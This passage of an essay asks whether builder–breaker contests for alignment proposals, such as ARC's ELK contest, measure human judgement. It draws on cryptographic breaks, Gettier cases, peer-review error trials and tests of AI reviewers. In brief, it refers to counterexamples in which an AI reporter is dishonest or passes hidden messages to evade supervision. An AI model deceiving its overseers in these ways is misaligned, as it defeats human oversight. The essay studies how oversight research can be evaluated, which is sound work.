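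Kani's theorem had been available for all of SIDH's eleven years, but nobody had published a way to use it against SIDH. People had been looking for attacks, and Castryck and Decru mention several, including one on versions with unbalanced settings. Just before posting their paper, they learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were pursuing related ideas.

More years of searching with the same tools would have added little confidence, as in the survival calculation with a capped hit rate. The low failure rate after the first year of NIST's competition is a fair guide to the risk that a typical surviving scheme would be broken, but no one could have used it to predict that SIKE was about to be.

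Related methods survived both breaks. In May 2026, NIST (2026) announced nine candidates for the third round of a later competition for signatures. They include UOV, the simpler method that Rainbow was built on, and SQIsign, which uses the same kind of walk between curves as SIKE but doesn't publish the extra points. Recent versions of SQIsign even use Kani's theorem to run faster.

### Security levels and attacks people can run

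Cryptographers could agree on these results quickly because the designers had stated exactly what an attacker shouldn't be able to do. At NIST's security level 1, breaking a design has to be at least as hard as searching for an AES-128 key. An attack that takes less work counts as a break even if it still needs far more computation than anyone could carry out.

Castryck and Decru also published their program. On 1 August 2022, two days after the forum message, Sutherland (2022) prepared a demonstration for other mathematicians, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*. It used the program to solve a challenge with a $50,000 prize from Microsoft in less than five minutes, so nobody in the audience had to judge whether the failure was plausible.

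An attack that fails to break a cipher can also produce a measurable result. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds and compare the work required. In 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview helped make the best-known kind of attack on a seven-round version 200–800 times faster. According to Хакер's *ИИ-модель Mythos обнаружила недостаток в постквантовом алгоритме HAWK* (2026), the attack would still need about 2¹⁰⁵ specially chosen messages, and the full cipher has three more rounds. Cryptographers can therefore measure how close the best attack has come to breaking the full cipher. A failed attempt to break an alignment proposal on paper provides no similar measurement.

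Counts of findings are less useful, even in cryptography. China opened its own competition for new cryptographic algorithms to public attack in September 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, reports 104 public findings in three days. An AI-assisted search on the first day found errors in the candidates' code, and on the second day other researchers broke five of the designs. A programmer can fix an error in the code without changing the design, so a total that combines them is a poor measure of the designs' quality.

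### A break that took a month to check

The most recent important break in NIST's competitions, that of the signature method HAWK, was harder to confirm. HAWK was first published in 2022 and was another of the nine candidates that NIST selected in May 2026. Its public key is an untidy description of a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that anyone who finds a tidy description of the same lattice can forge signatures.

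HAWK's designers had already repaired it once. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry of the lattice that broke the mathematical assumption behind the method, and the designers reworded the assumption to allow for that symmetry. van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved that an attacker who knew any other non-obvious symmetry could halve the number of security bits, reducing the work of an attack to about its square root. They didn't find such a symmetry, and said their work gave confidence in the reworded assumption.

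Mythos Preview helped find one about a year later. Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis (2026) prove that recovering a key for HAWK-*n* reduces to finding shortest vectors in *n*/2 + 1 dimensions, or 257 for HAWK-512. Their attack combines the symmetry with earlier methods, including van Gent and Pulles's. According to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*, the model worked for around 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing.

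Хакер reports that people then needed almost a month to understand the method and convince themselves it was correct. The published program works only on HAWK-256, a deliberately weakened test version, where it takes an average of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Attacking the full-size versions is still impractical, so nobody can confirm the result for them by running the attack. On 29 July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) couldn't find an independent reproduction even for the test version. Later that day, HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their design.

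Doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored most of its security but made it slower or bulkier than its competitors. The designers gave up because NIST was comparing candidates on efficiency as well as safety. This resembles ARC's condition that a solution to ELK should add little to the cost of training. The seriousness of a break depended on how much efficiency people would sacrifice to repair it, and in NIST's competition everyone could compare those sacrifices.

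The HAWK case also weakens the claim that a flaw is always easy to confirm once somebody has found it. If AI systems take days to produce sophisticated attacks and specialists need weeks to check them, the number of confirmed breaks will depend partly on how many specialists are available. Alignment researchers would have the same bottleneck, and they would have to check flaws without exact definitions.

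### Counterexamples to a definition of knowledge

Philosophy has the record most like a builder–breaker round. Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief, meaning that someone knows a thing if it's true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. In a three-page 1963 paper, Edmund Gettier described two cases in which someone meets all three conditions and still doesn't seem to know.

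In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified, but it's true only by accident.

The time to break is as uncertain here as it was for debate. A. J. Ayer published a version of the definition in 1956, but in 1948 Bertrand Russell had already described someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. Russell used the example to show that true belief isn't always knowledge, and didn't apply it to a definition that also requires justification. The break came eight years before Ayer's definition if Russell's example counts, and seven years after it if not.

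Michael Clark proposed a repair in the same year. Smith relies on a false belief, that Jones will get the job, so Clark required all of a person's grounds to be true. John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat published a counterexample in 1964. In 1967 Alvin Goldman suggested instead that the fact has to cause the belief in a suitable way. He later gave up the original form of this account because of an example he credited to Carl Ginet. A driver sees a real barn and believes it's a barn, but nearly everything else in the area that looks like a barn is a painted front. The barn causes the belief in the ordinary way, yet most philosophers say the driver doesn't know it's a barn.

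Other repairs failed because they excluded too much. Under one, a person knows something only if no further truth would undermine their reasons for believing it. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson tested this condition in 1969 with a case in which a witness sees a man called Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother has said that he was miles away and that his identical twin was in the library, but she made the twin up. It's true that she said this, and hearing it would give the witness reason to doubt, so the condition implies that the witness doesn't know who took the book. The witness surely does know, so Lehrer and Paxson had to refine the condition. The original condition's error is a false alarm in the sense used for breakers, because it rejects a sound case.

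In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994), Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for defeating a whole family of definitions:

1. Take a belief that meets every condition in the definition except truth.
2. Let the belief be false through bad luck, which is possible as long as the other conditions don't guarantee truth.
3. Add a second piece of luck that makes it true after all, for a reason unconnected with the person's evidence.

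In her example, Mary sees a man in a chair and believes her husband is in the living room. The man is her husband's brother, who she has every reason to think is somewhere else. But her husband is also in the room, out of her sight, so her belief is true. The recipe works against any standard of justification that a false belief can meet. A definition of knowledge can avoid the problem by requiring grounds that guarantee truth, but then people may know very little, because most of their evidence isn't that good.

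A student who has learned the recipe can break a new definition of this kind in minutes, much like someone who has memorised ARC's counterexamples. On a chart of the time to break, the recipe would look like a sudden improvement in the whole field's judgement. The recipe was a real discovery and the original break was deep, but each later use only repeats that discovery.

### What a counterexample in philosophy proves

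People agree more about Gettier's cases than about what follows from them. In 2017 Edouard Machery and colleagues reported that most participants in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States denied that the characters in such cases had knowledge. But philosophers have not agreed on an analysis of knowledge. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about a quarter still accepted or leaned towards analysing knowledge as justified true belief. Most of the others favoured either a different analysis or the view that knowledge has no analysis.

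In *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003), Brian Weatherson asked whether philosophers should have abandoned the definition. Gettier's argument relies on an intuition that Smith doesn't know. Weatherson argues that a simple, systematic theory that matches our intuitions about nearly all cases may be more trustworthy than the few that conflict with it, especially if respecting them would require a complicated theory full of exceptions. Philosophers might then do better to keep the definition and explain why the cases mislead people. Zoologists similarly overrode a common judgement when they stopped classifying whales as fish.

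This doubt does not apply to most ELK counterexamples, because ARC's rules excluded debatable answers. But Weatherson's question still applies when the players judge whether a failure is plausible, because that judgment also rests on intuition.

Philosophers also can't tell how good their critics are at recognising a correct analysis of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that knowledge is more basic than belief and justification, and that nobody should expect to define it in terms of them. If he is right, the critics were correct to reject every analysis, but otherwise they may have rejected the right one. Sixty years of counterexamples don't settle whether he is right, because the record contains no analysis that philosophers know to be sound.

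### A proof that stood for eleven years

Mathematicians sometimes discover that a published proof is wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890.

Kempe used the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He removed that country, coloured the rest of the map and then put it back. If its neighbours used only three colours, it could have the fourth. If it had four neighbours in four different colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around it, he looked at the chain of red and green countries that began at the red neighbour. If this chain didn't reach the green neighbour, he could swap red and green along it, which freed red. If it did, the chain separated the blue neighbour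 from the yellow one, so he could swap blue and yellow on one side of it instead.

When a country's five neighbours use all four colours, one colour appears twice, and Kempe sometimes needed two colour swaps. Each swap is valid on its own, but the first can change the chains that the second depends on. Heawood drew a map, simple enough to check by hand, on which doing both swaps gives two bordering countries the same colour.

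Heawood refuted Kempe's proof, but part of the argument survived. He used the sound part to prove that five colours are enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a method that still relied on Kempe's chains. Readers in the 1880s had therefore accepted a true statement for a bad reason. They were right that four colours are enough but wrong that Kempe had proved it, so their score would depend on which of these verdicts was recorded.

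Appel and Haken's proof depended on a computer working through nearly 2,000 configurations, and many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof they couldn't read in full. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which the program Coq checked every logical step, including the steps that justified the computer's calculations. As with Lorell's Lean proof, people still had to check the statement, but that meant reading a page or two of definitions instead of hundreds of pages of argument.

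Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, shows how much work formal proofs can save reviewers. Hales announced his proof in 1998. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a team that completed a formal proof, which a computer could check, in 2014. Preparing it took more than a decade of work, although AI-written proofs are now greatly reducing that work.

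Formal checking removes the kind of error Kempe made. But a proof about an honest reporter would need premises about what models learn, and Coq couldn't check those premises.

### When a record of breaks was informative

The three fields suggest seven conditions under which breaks told people something about a community's judgement.

| Condition | NIST's competition | Definitions of knowledge | Four-colour proof | Builder–breaker rounds |
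|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides know beforehand what counts as a break | Yes, from the security levels | Partly: a clear case must come out wrong | Yes | Partly: ARC stated its rules, but plausibility has no fixed threshold |
| People other than the finder can confirm a break | Yes, though HAWK's took weeks | Mostly, for single cases | Yes, with a drawing | Sometimes |
| The list of proposals is public before anyone knows the outcomes | Yes | No | No | No: ARC didn't publish all 197 entries |
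| Somebody commits to a verdict before the break | Yes, when NIST selects candidates | Rarely | Yes, when mathematicians accept a proof | Rarely |
| People keep attacking the survivors | Yes, especially the leading candidates | Yes | Too little to find the mistake for eleven years | Only for a few well-known proposals |
| New breaks usually need new ideas | Often | Not after Zagzebski's recipe | Yes | No: a few counterexamples defeated about 90% of ELK entries |
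| People eventually learn which proposals were sound | Partly, from years of failed attacks | No | Yes, from a later proof | No |

A field can confirm counterexamples easily and still leave little evidence of how well it judges proposals. Most readers could confirm a Gettier case within minutes, but we learn very little from the record of such cases about whether philosophers would recognise a correct analysis. Measuring a field's judgement also doesn't require certainty about which proposals are sound. Cryptographers have no proof that any of NIST's surviving candidates is secure, but they can compare NIST's choices, which have known dates, with what later happened to each design. About a third of its second-round choices had a flaw that NIST had missed.

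Builder–breaker rounds don't fully meet any of the seven conditions. Organisers could meet the two about lists and verdicts without any advance in alignment research. They would publish every entry and, before the breakers start, have a panel record how likely each is to survive, much as NIST's selections did. In ARC's contest, the judges looked for a counterexample and decided on a prize in the same step, so there was no earlier opinion that a counterexample could prove wrong.

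## Controlled tests of flaw-finding by people and AI systems

ARC never knew how many flaws it had missed in the ELK entries. In an experiment with planted errors, the organisers can count how many were missed. Medical journals have run such experiments on their own reviewers since at least the 1990s.

### Journal reviewers and planted errors

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports made no significant difference to how many weaknesses they found. Reviewers who didn't know who had written the paper had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although that estimate is imprecise. Hiding the names may therefore have changed reviewers' verdicts without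 changing their ability to find flaws.

William Baxt and colleagues got a similar result in the same year with an invented trial of a migraine treatment that contained ten major errors. About 200 reviewers found roughly a third of the errors on average. About two-thirds of the reviewers missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, also tested whether reviewers could improve. They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers. About 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, agreed to take part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full day of training, another received a training package to use at home, and a third got no training. The second paper arrived two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

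In the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The table shows the averages for the other two papers.

| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| One-day workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Package at home | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error out of nine. By the third paper, the groups no longer differed significantly after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' starting scores.

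The untrained group's results suggest that speed can be a misleading measure of progress. These reviewers found 27% more errors in the third paper than in the second and spent less time on it, so their hours per flaw fell without any training. They may have benefited from practice, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to find. The weakest reviewers may also have left. People who dropped out after the first paper had found 2.11 errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed.

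Training also made reviewers harsher. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. These figures can't distinguish better judgement from a greater willingness to reject any paper, because all three papers in the trial deserved rejection.

Later evidence adds little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarises a 2023 review of ten randomised trials, only one of which measured how many errors reviewers detected. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These figures probably come from the same data as those for Schroter and colleagues' third paper, since they are so close. Cochrane has low confidence in the result.

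Experience may not help reviewers much either. The European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2011) reports a study in which the editors of an emergency medicine journal rated every review they received over 14 years. Most reviewers' scores slowly declined. The ratings measured a review's overall quality, which is harder to judge than the number of planted errors it mentions. In the BMJ trial, two people who separately counted the planted errors each review mentioned agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), while two editors who rated the quality of the same reviews agreed less well (0.65).

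### What low detection would mean for a contest

Counting how many planted errors reviewers report may understate their ability, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, described putting eight errors into a paper and sending it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One of those reviewers replied in Times Higher Education that they had told the journal the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more.

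Under the worst-case standard, one valid counterexample is enough, so a reviewer who finds one flaw and misses the rest has still done what is required. Most of the BMJ's reviewers recommended rejecting papers even though they had missed most of the major errors. But those papers were unusually easy to reject, because each had nine major errors. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, the probability of finding at least one of nine is 1 − 0.71⁹, or about 95%. For a proposal with a single flaw, it is 29%. A breaker's record against proposals with many flaws is therefore weak evidence of how often they would find the only flaw in a careful proposal.

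More reviewers would help if they missed different things. Four reviewers who each had an independent 29% chance of finding a flaw would all miss it about a quarter of the time. But the BMJ's reviewers tended to find the same error. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a further analysis of the trial, reports that the error reviewers found most often in all three papers was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it. Since the average for all nine errors was about a third or less, reviewers must have found most of the others much less often. The errors they tended to miss included those about the study's context.

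A contest without planted flaws would have recorded many independent reports of biased assignment and very few reports of other flaws. The organisers might reasonably have concluded that the paper had one serious problem and that their reviewers were good at finding it.

Some errors are hard to notice even though anyone could confirm them. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Each discrepancy was a pair of statements that couldn't both be true, so a reader who saw the two side by side would have needed no special knowledge to recognise the problem.

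### People working with AI critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of short summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead. But the models could sometimes pick out the worse of two answers without being able to explain its flaws in a critique.

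OpenAI followed this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code written by other models. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. An organiser who recorded only how many bugs the team found and how quickly would have missed most of the people's contribution, which was mainly to reduce false alarms.

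Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, collected votes from users of a public website on comments by OpenAIReview, an AI reviewer that had written 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. About 59% of the votes were favourable (1.44 likes for each dislike). Users who gave a reason for disliking a comment usually said it was wrong or trivial. These votes are a weak measure of accuracy, since people may dislike a valid criticism of their own paper or approve of a mistaken one that sounds helpful. The votes also don't reveal what the AI reviewer missed.

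### AI systems that look for counterexamples

A contest for alignment proposals needs breakers who can produce a counterexample. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this for subtly wrong programs that people had submitted to programming competitions. The model had to find a permitted input for which the program gave the wrong answer. In a simple invented example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with zero as its best value so far. It gives the right answer for any list that contains a positive number, but for −3 and −5 it answers 0.

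A computer can check such a counterexample by running the faulty program and a correct one on the same input and comparing their outputs. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the 324 programs, although its competition rating suggested it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Giving it a correct solution barely raised its success rate. Sinha and colleagues conclude that finding the flaw in a solution can be harder for models than solving the problem.

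The two percentages come from tasks of unequal difficulty. Sinha and colleagues gave priority to wrong programs that had passed all the competition's tests before a human expert broke them. They also removed every problem for which random inputs exposed the error, so their result is about flaws that are hard to find. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

Newer models have produced counterexamples to open conjectures in mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen papers and gave GPT models three attempts at each conjecture. Random selection matters because famous successes don't show how often a model fails. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. When language models reviewed these 125 answers, 105 (84%) held up.

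No mathematician has verified those answers as part of the study, so the number of correct ones is unknown. Checking would probably get harder as the models improved. The counterexamples from the third attempt typically involved more complicated arguments for why they refuted the conjecture. Confirming all 70 would also require knowing the subjects of 70 different papers.

Formal proof could reduce this work. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) criticises an earlier test of AI-written counterexamples because its answers were in ordinary language and so hard to check rigorously. It has models write counterexamples in Lean, the proof-checking program that confirmed the natural-latents conjecture, but its problems are at undergraduate level. Counterexamples to ELK proposals would be much harder to check this way, because somebody has to decide whether a story about a dishonest reporter is plausible.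 By contrast, a competition program's output is either right or wrong, and a mathematical conjecture has an exact statement.

### AI systems that read research papers

Research papers are closer to conceptual proposals, because a reader has to follow an argument in ordinary language. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors in an average attempt and 38% in four attempts. In four attempts it found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images.

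Only 6% of o3's reports matched an error on the list, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reports to find one known error. Son and colleagues counted every other report as false. Some of these may have identified real errors missing from the list, but the researchers thought this very unlikely after specialists examined a sample of the models' answers.

Detection rates were much higher in several tests from 2026. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), AI systems planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. The errors included wrong signs in equations, numbers that didn't match, misdescribed references, and methods that didn't fit the results. Of the twelve AI reviewers tested, the best in astrophysics found 71% of the errors, and the best in machine learning, a different system, found 81%. The strongest systems found 57–73%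 of the subtlest errors.

Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. OpenAIReview, using the model GPT-5.5, found 72% of the errors. OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time and compares each passage with a running summary of what came before. This method helped most with errors of reasoning, the category closest to what a breaker looks for. It found 68% of these, compared with 37% when a model read the whole paper in response to a single instruction.

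In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI systems found nearly all the errors in his first version, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best system then found 71.

| Test | Errors | Best single system | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors in 83 papers | 21% | 94% of reports matched no known error |
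| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 planted errors in 30 papers | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | Under 10% of reports clearly false, for most systems |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted errors in eight subject areas | 72% | Users' most common complaint, along with trivial comments |
| Litvak | 100 planted errors in 10 papers | 71% | Not measured |

Models improved over the year or so that the table covers, but the errors also changed, so the rise from finding a fifth of errors to finding most of them doesn't measure the models' improvement alone. Son and colleagues used mistakes that scientists had made and failed to notice before releasing their papers. The 2026 tests used planted errors. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, an AI system chose them, so they may be of kinds that such systems easily recognise. Litvak warns that nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real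 papers. His discarded first version shows how much a detection rate depends on the person who writes the errors.

The table doesn't show that AI systems are better than people either. BMJ reviewers found about 30% of the planted errors, but they read different papers from the AI systems, received no payment, and could stop once they had decided to reject. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same papers and instructions.

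All of these tests use errors that can be checked. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately left out questions of interpretation, significance and the adequacy of experiments, which generally have no agreed answers to score against. Whether an alignment proposal would work is also such a question, so a high score at finding misprinted equations is weak evidence that an AI breaker can judge an assumption about how future models will learn. Carlsmith's suggestion of hiding subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments would provide more relevant evidence, because it would test the kind of reasoning needed to judge alignment proposals while still having known answers.

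### False alarms when the papers aren't sound

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running the reviewers on the original papers, without the planted errors. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, had the best astrophysics score. It raised 106 issues in the 15 original papers, and judges decided that three of them (2.8%) were clearly false.

This figure is a share of the issues, not of the papers, so the false-alarm rate isn't as low as it sounds. Skepthical raised an average of seven issues per original paper, and an editor who rejected every paper in which it found a problem would have accepted few, if any. Many of the issues were probably real, since published research contains mistakes that nobody planted. The original papers therefore can't serve as the sound controls that a test of breakers needs.

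The count of false alarms may also be inaccurate. AI systems did most of the judging, and Skepthical's own mathematics component checked the mathematical issues, which turned out to be the least reliable kind. Across the leading systems, the checks rejected 30% of the mathematical issues in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A human compared the count of detected errors with their own reading for only one paper, and didn't check the false alarms.

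Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran OpenAIReview on machine learning conference papers. With GPT-5.5, it made an average of 22 comments on papers that reviewers and readers had received badly, and 16 on papers that had won awards, high scores or many citations. The number of comments helps to rank papers, since the worse of two papers got more comments 83% of the time. But a comment's existence is almost no evidence that a paper is bad, because the good papers got plenty of comments too. ARC's worst-case standard requires a decision on whether any one of those comments describes a fatal flaw, which a ranking doesn't provide.

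False alarms are a more serious problem when flaws are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) studies AI tools that look for references to papers that don't exist. If 2% of references are fake, more than 95% of the warnings from some tools are false. At that rate, 1,000 references would include 20 fakes. For example, a tool that caught 18 of them but also flagged 40% of the genuine references (392 of 980) would give 410 warnings, and only about 4% of those would be right.

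The proportions are probably reversed for alignment proposals. Suppose 950 of 1,000 proposals are flawed and a breaker has the same rates, catching 90% of flawed proposals and rejecting 40% of sound ones. It rejects 855 flawed proposals and 20 sound ones, so about 98% of its rejections are correct. Anyone who checked a sample of those rejections would think the breaker was excellent, even though it rejects 40% of the sound proposals. Users of citation checkers notice this fault quickly because they run into the false alarms, but in a breaker it could go unnoticed for years.

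### Errors that every system missed

Pooling the reports of several AI systems increases the share of errors found. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together found 83% of the planted errors, compared with 72% for the best single model. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best single system. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models.

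The seven errors that nobody found are more informative than the 93 that were found. Litvak lists results for 11 systems, which missed between 29 and 70 errors each. If their misses had been unrelated, the chance of all 11 missing a particular error would have been about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. The systems must therefore share some weaknesses, and more systems of the same general kind might never find the remaining seven.

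All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about whether the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful human reviewer would ask about the missing statements, but no AI system did. He compares this with AbsenceBench, a test in which models had to identify the parts removed from a document. The models did badly even when they had the original document.

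Conceptual proposals can fail in the same way, because the fatal problem may be an assumption that the builder never wrote down. The ELK entries that ignored the possibility of hidden messages didn't contain a false sentence about them, so a breaker had to think of something the proposal didn't mention. If AI breakers are good at finding wrong statements and poor at noticing missing ones, they could add breaks to the record much faster without finding the flaws that matter most. Seven errors in ten psychology papers are too few to show that this is a general weakness, and newer models may do better.

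### Whose improvement a faster record shows

When AI systems help people look for flaws, the time needed to break a proposal can fall while human judgement stays the same. Suppose a team takes 60 hours to break a typical proposal without AI and 40 hours with it. Two years later, the same team takes 4 hours with newer AI tools. If it would still need 60 hours without AI, the tools account for all of the improvement.

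Even when AI systems help find flaws, the field's ability to verify proposals still depends on human judgment. Some people would disagree because they count tools as part of the field's capacity, and mathematicians aren't generally thought to have become worse at checking proofs because Lean does some of it for them. But Lean checks every step by fixed rules, whereas an AI breaker can miss a flaw or report one that doesn't exist. People then have to decide whether to believe its results, and that decision is most important for proposals about supervising AI systems that people can't otherwise trust. If people can't tell a valid counterexample from a convincing but invalid one, a faster AI breaker will mainly lead them to wrong verdicts sooner.

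It isn't always clear how much of a result to credit to an AI tool and how much to the people directing it. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code, an AI agent, with the same model and software but two sets of instructions. With a one-sentence request for a referee's report, the agent found 29% of the errors in astrophysics and 34% in machine learning. With detailed instructions, it found 61% and 73%. In astrophysics, the detailed instructions led it to write and run programs to check the numbers, which it hadn't done with the short request. The gain therefore came from what people had learned about directing the agent.

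In the astrophysics test, Claude Code could download cited papers but never did, even with the detailed instructions. Skepthical, whose design forces it to read the cited papers, found 47% of the errors about references, compared with Claude Code's 27%. An organiser who recorded only that breakers "had access to the literature" would have missed this difference. A useful log would need to include the exact instructions and what the AI system did.

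Keeping the old tools for comparison is difficult. Litvak points out that companies update some models without changing their names, and that commercial reviewing tools don't show their version. Zubeldia and colleagues expect companies to withdraw the models used in their study, after which nobody will be able to repeat the results exactly. Organisers who want to rerun today's AI breaker in 2030 would have to use a model whose files they can store, even if it isn't the best one available.

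### Rounds without AI help

Organisers could regularly assign breakers at random to work without AI or with current AI tools. Both groups would get a fixed number of hours and the same kind of proposals, some with planted flaws and some sound ones as controls. If the group without AI caught a growing share of the flaws over several years, without rejecting more of the sound proposals, human breakers would have improved.

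The random assignment is important because, if people chose their own group, those who were best without AI might volunteer to work without it. The organisers would also have to supervise the sessions, because the curl project's experience with its reporting form suggests that people stop admitting to AI use when it counts against them.

A flat result in rounds without AI would have more than one explanation. Breakers who rely on AI every day may lose practice at searching for flaws alone but get better at judging what an AI breaker tells them. Those rounds can't measure the second skill, which may be the one the field needs most.

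### Grading AI-written counterexamples

Organisers could measure this ability by giving people a mixture of valid and invalid counterexamples, all written by AI systems, and asking which ones are valid. Suppose there are 20 of each, and the graders accept 18 of the valid ones and 12 of the invalid ones. They accept 90% of the valid counterexamples, but 40% of those they accept are invalid. If next year's AI systems produce valid and invalid counterexamples in the same proportion but twice as fast, the log will contain twice as many accepted counterexamples, and 40% of them will still be invalid.

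To test graders, organisers would need counterexamples already known to be valid or invalid. They could start with small mathematical claims that have counterexamples checked in the proof assistant Lean, and have a model explain each one in ordinary language. To make the invalid half, they could change one condition so that the example no longer refutes the claim, and keep only the explanations that still sound convincing. This would test graders on known answers, but not on whether a story about a future AI system is plausible. For that, organisers could use failure stories whose writers later withdrew them, like Christiano's story about simulating atoms, as long as the graders hadn't read about them.

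The invalid examples should be as persuasive as possible, because easy ones would make the graders look better than they are. CriticGPT was trained to find real bugs but also reported imaginary ones. Bowkis and colleagues warned that reviewers may be most likely to miss errors like these.

The organisers should also record how long each verdict takes. If grading a claimed flaw takes much longer than finding it, as it did with the attack on HAWK, graders may come under pressure and start to accept whatever sounds right.

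### An archive of proposals that no model has seen

If a new AI system breaks old proposals faster than the original breakers did, the reason may be that its training data included their counterexamples. Designers of recent tests have tried several ways to deal with this problem. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after every model's training cutoff. Sinha and colleagues chose a competition website that doesn't reveal the inputs that broke difficult submissions. Litvak published everything because he thinks other people can easily make a new test, though he says publishing destroys the value of his own.

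None of these solutions works well for a comparison over many years. A proposal published after a model's training data ended is new to that model but not to later models.

Organisers could instead build a sealed archive now. Builders would submit proposals, the organisers would plant flaws in some of them, and nobody would publish any of them. Each year the organisers would give a random sample to that year's breakers, with and without AI. They would use each proposal only once, since the breakers might talk about it and the AI company might keep the text its model was given. They would also run the stored AI breaker on every sample. If its hit rate stayed the same from year to year, the samples were probably equally difficult, and any change in the human results would reflect a change in the humans.

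Such an archive would have to be large. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 70%, organisers would need about 90 flawed proposals in each of the two years they compare. ARC's 197 entries would have been just about enough for one comparison if they had all been unrelated. But most belonged to a few families, so breakers who learned one new counterexample could have raised their hit rate on dozens of entries at once.
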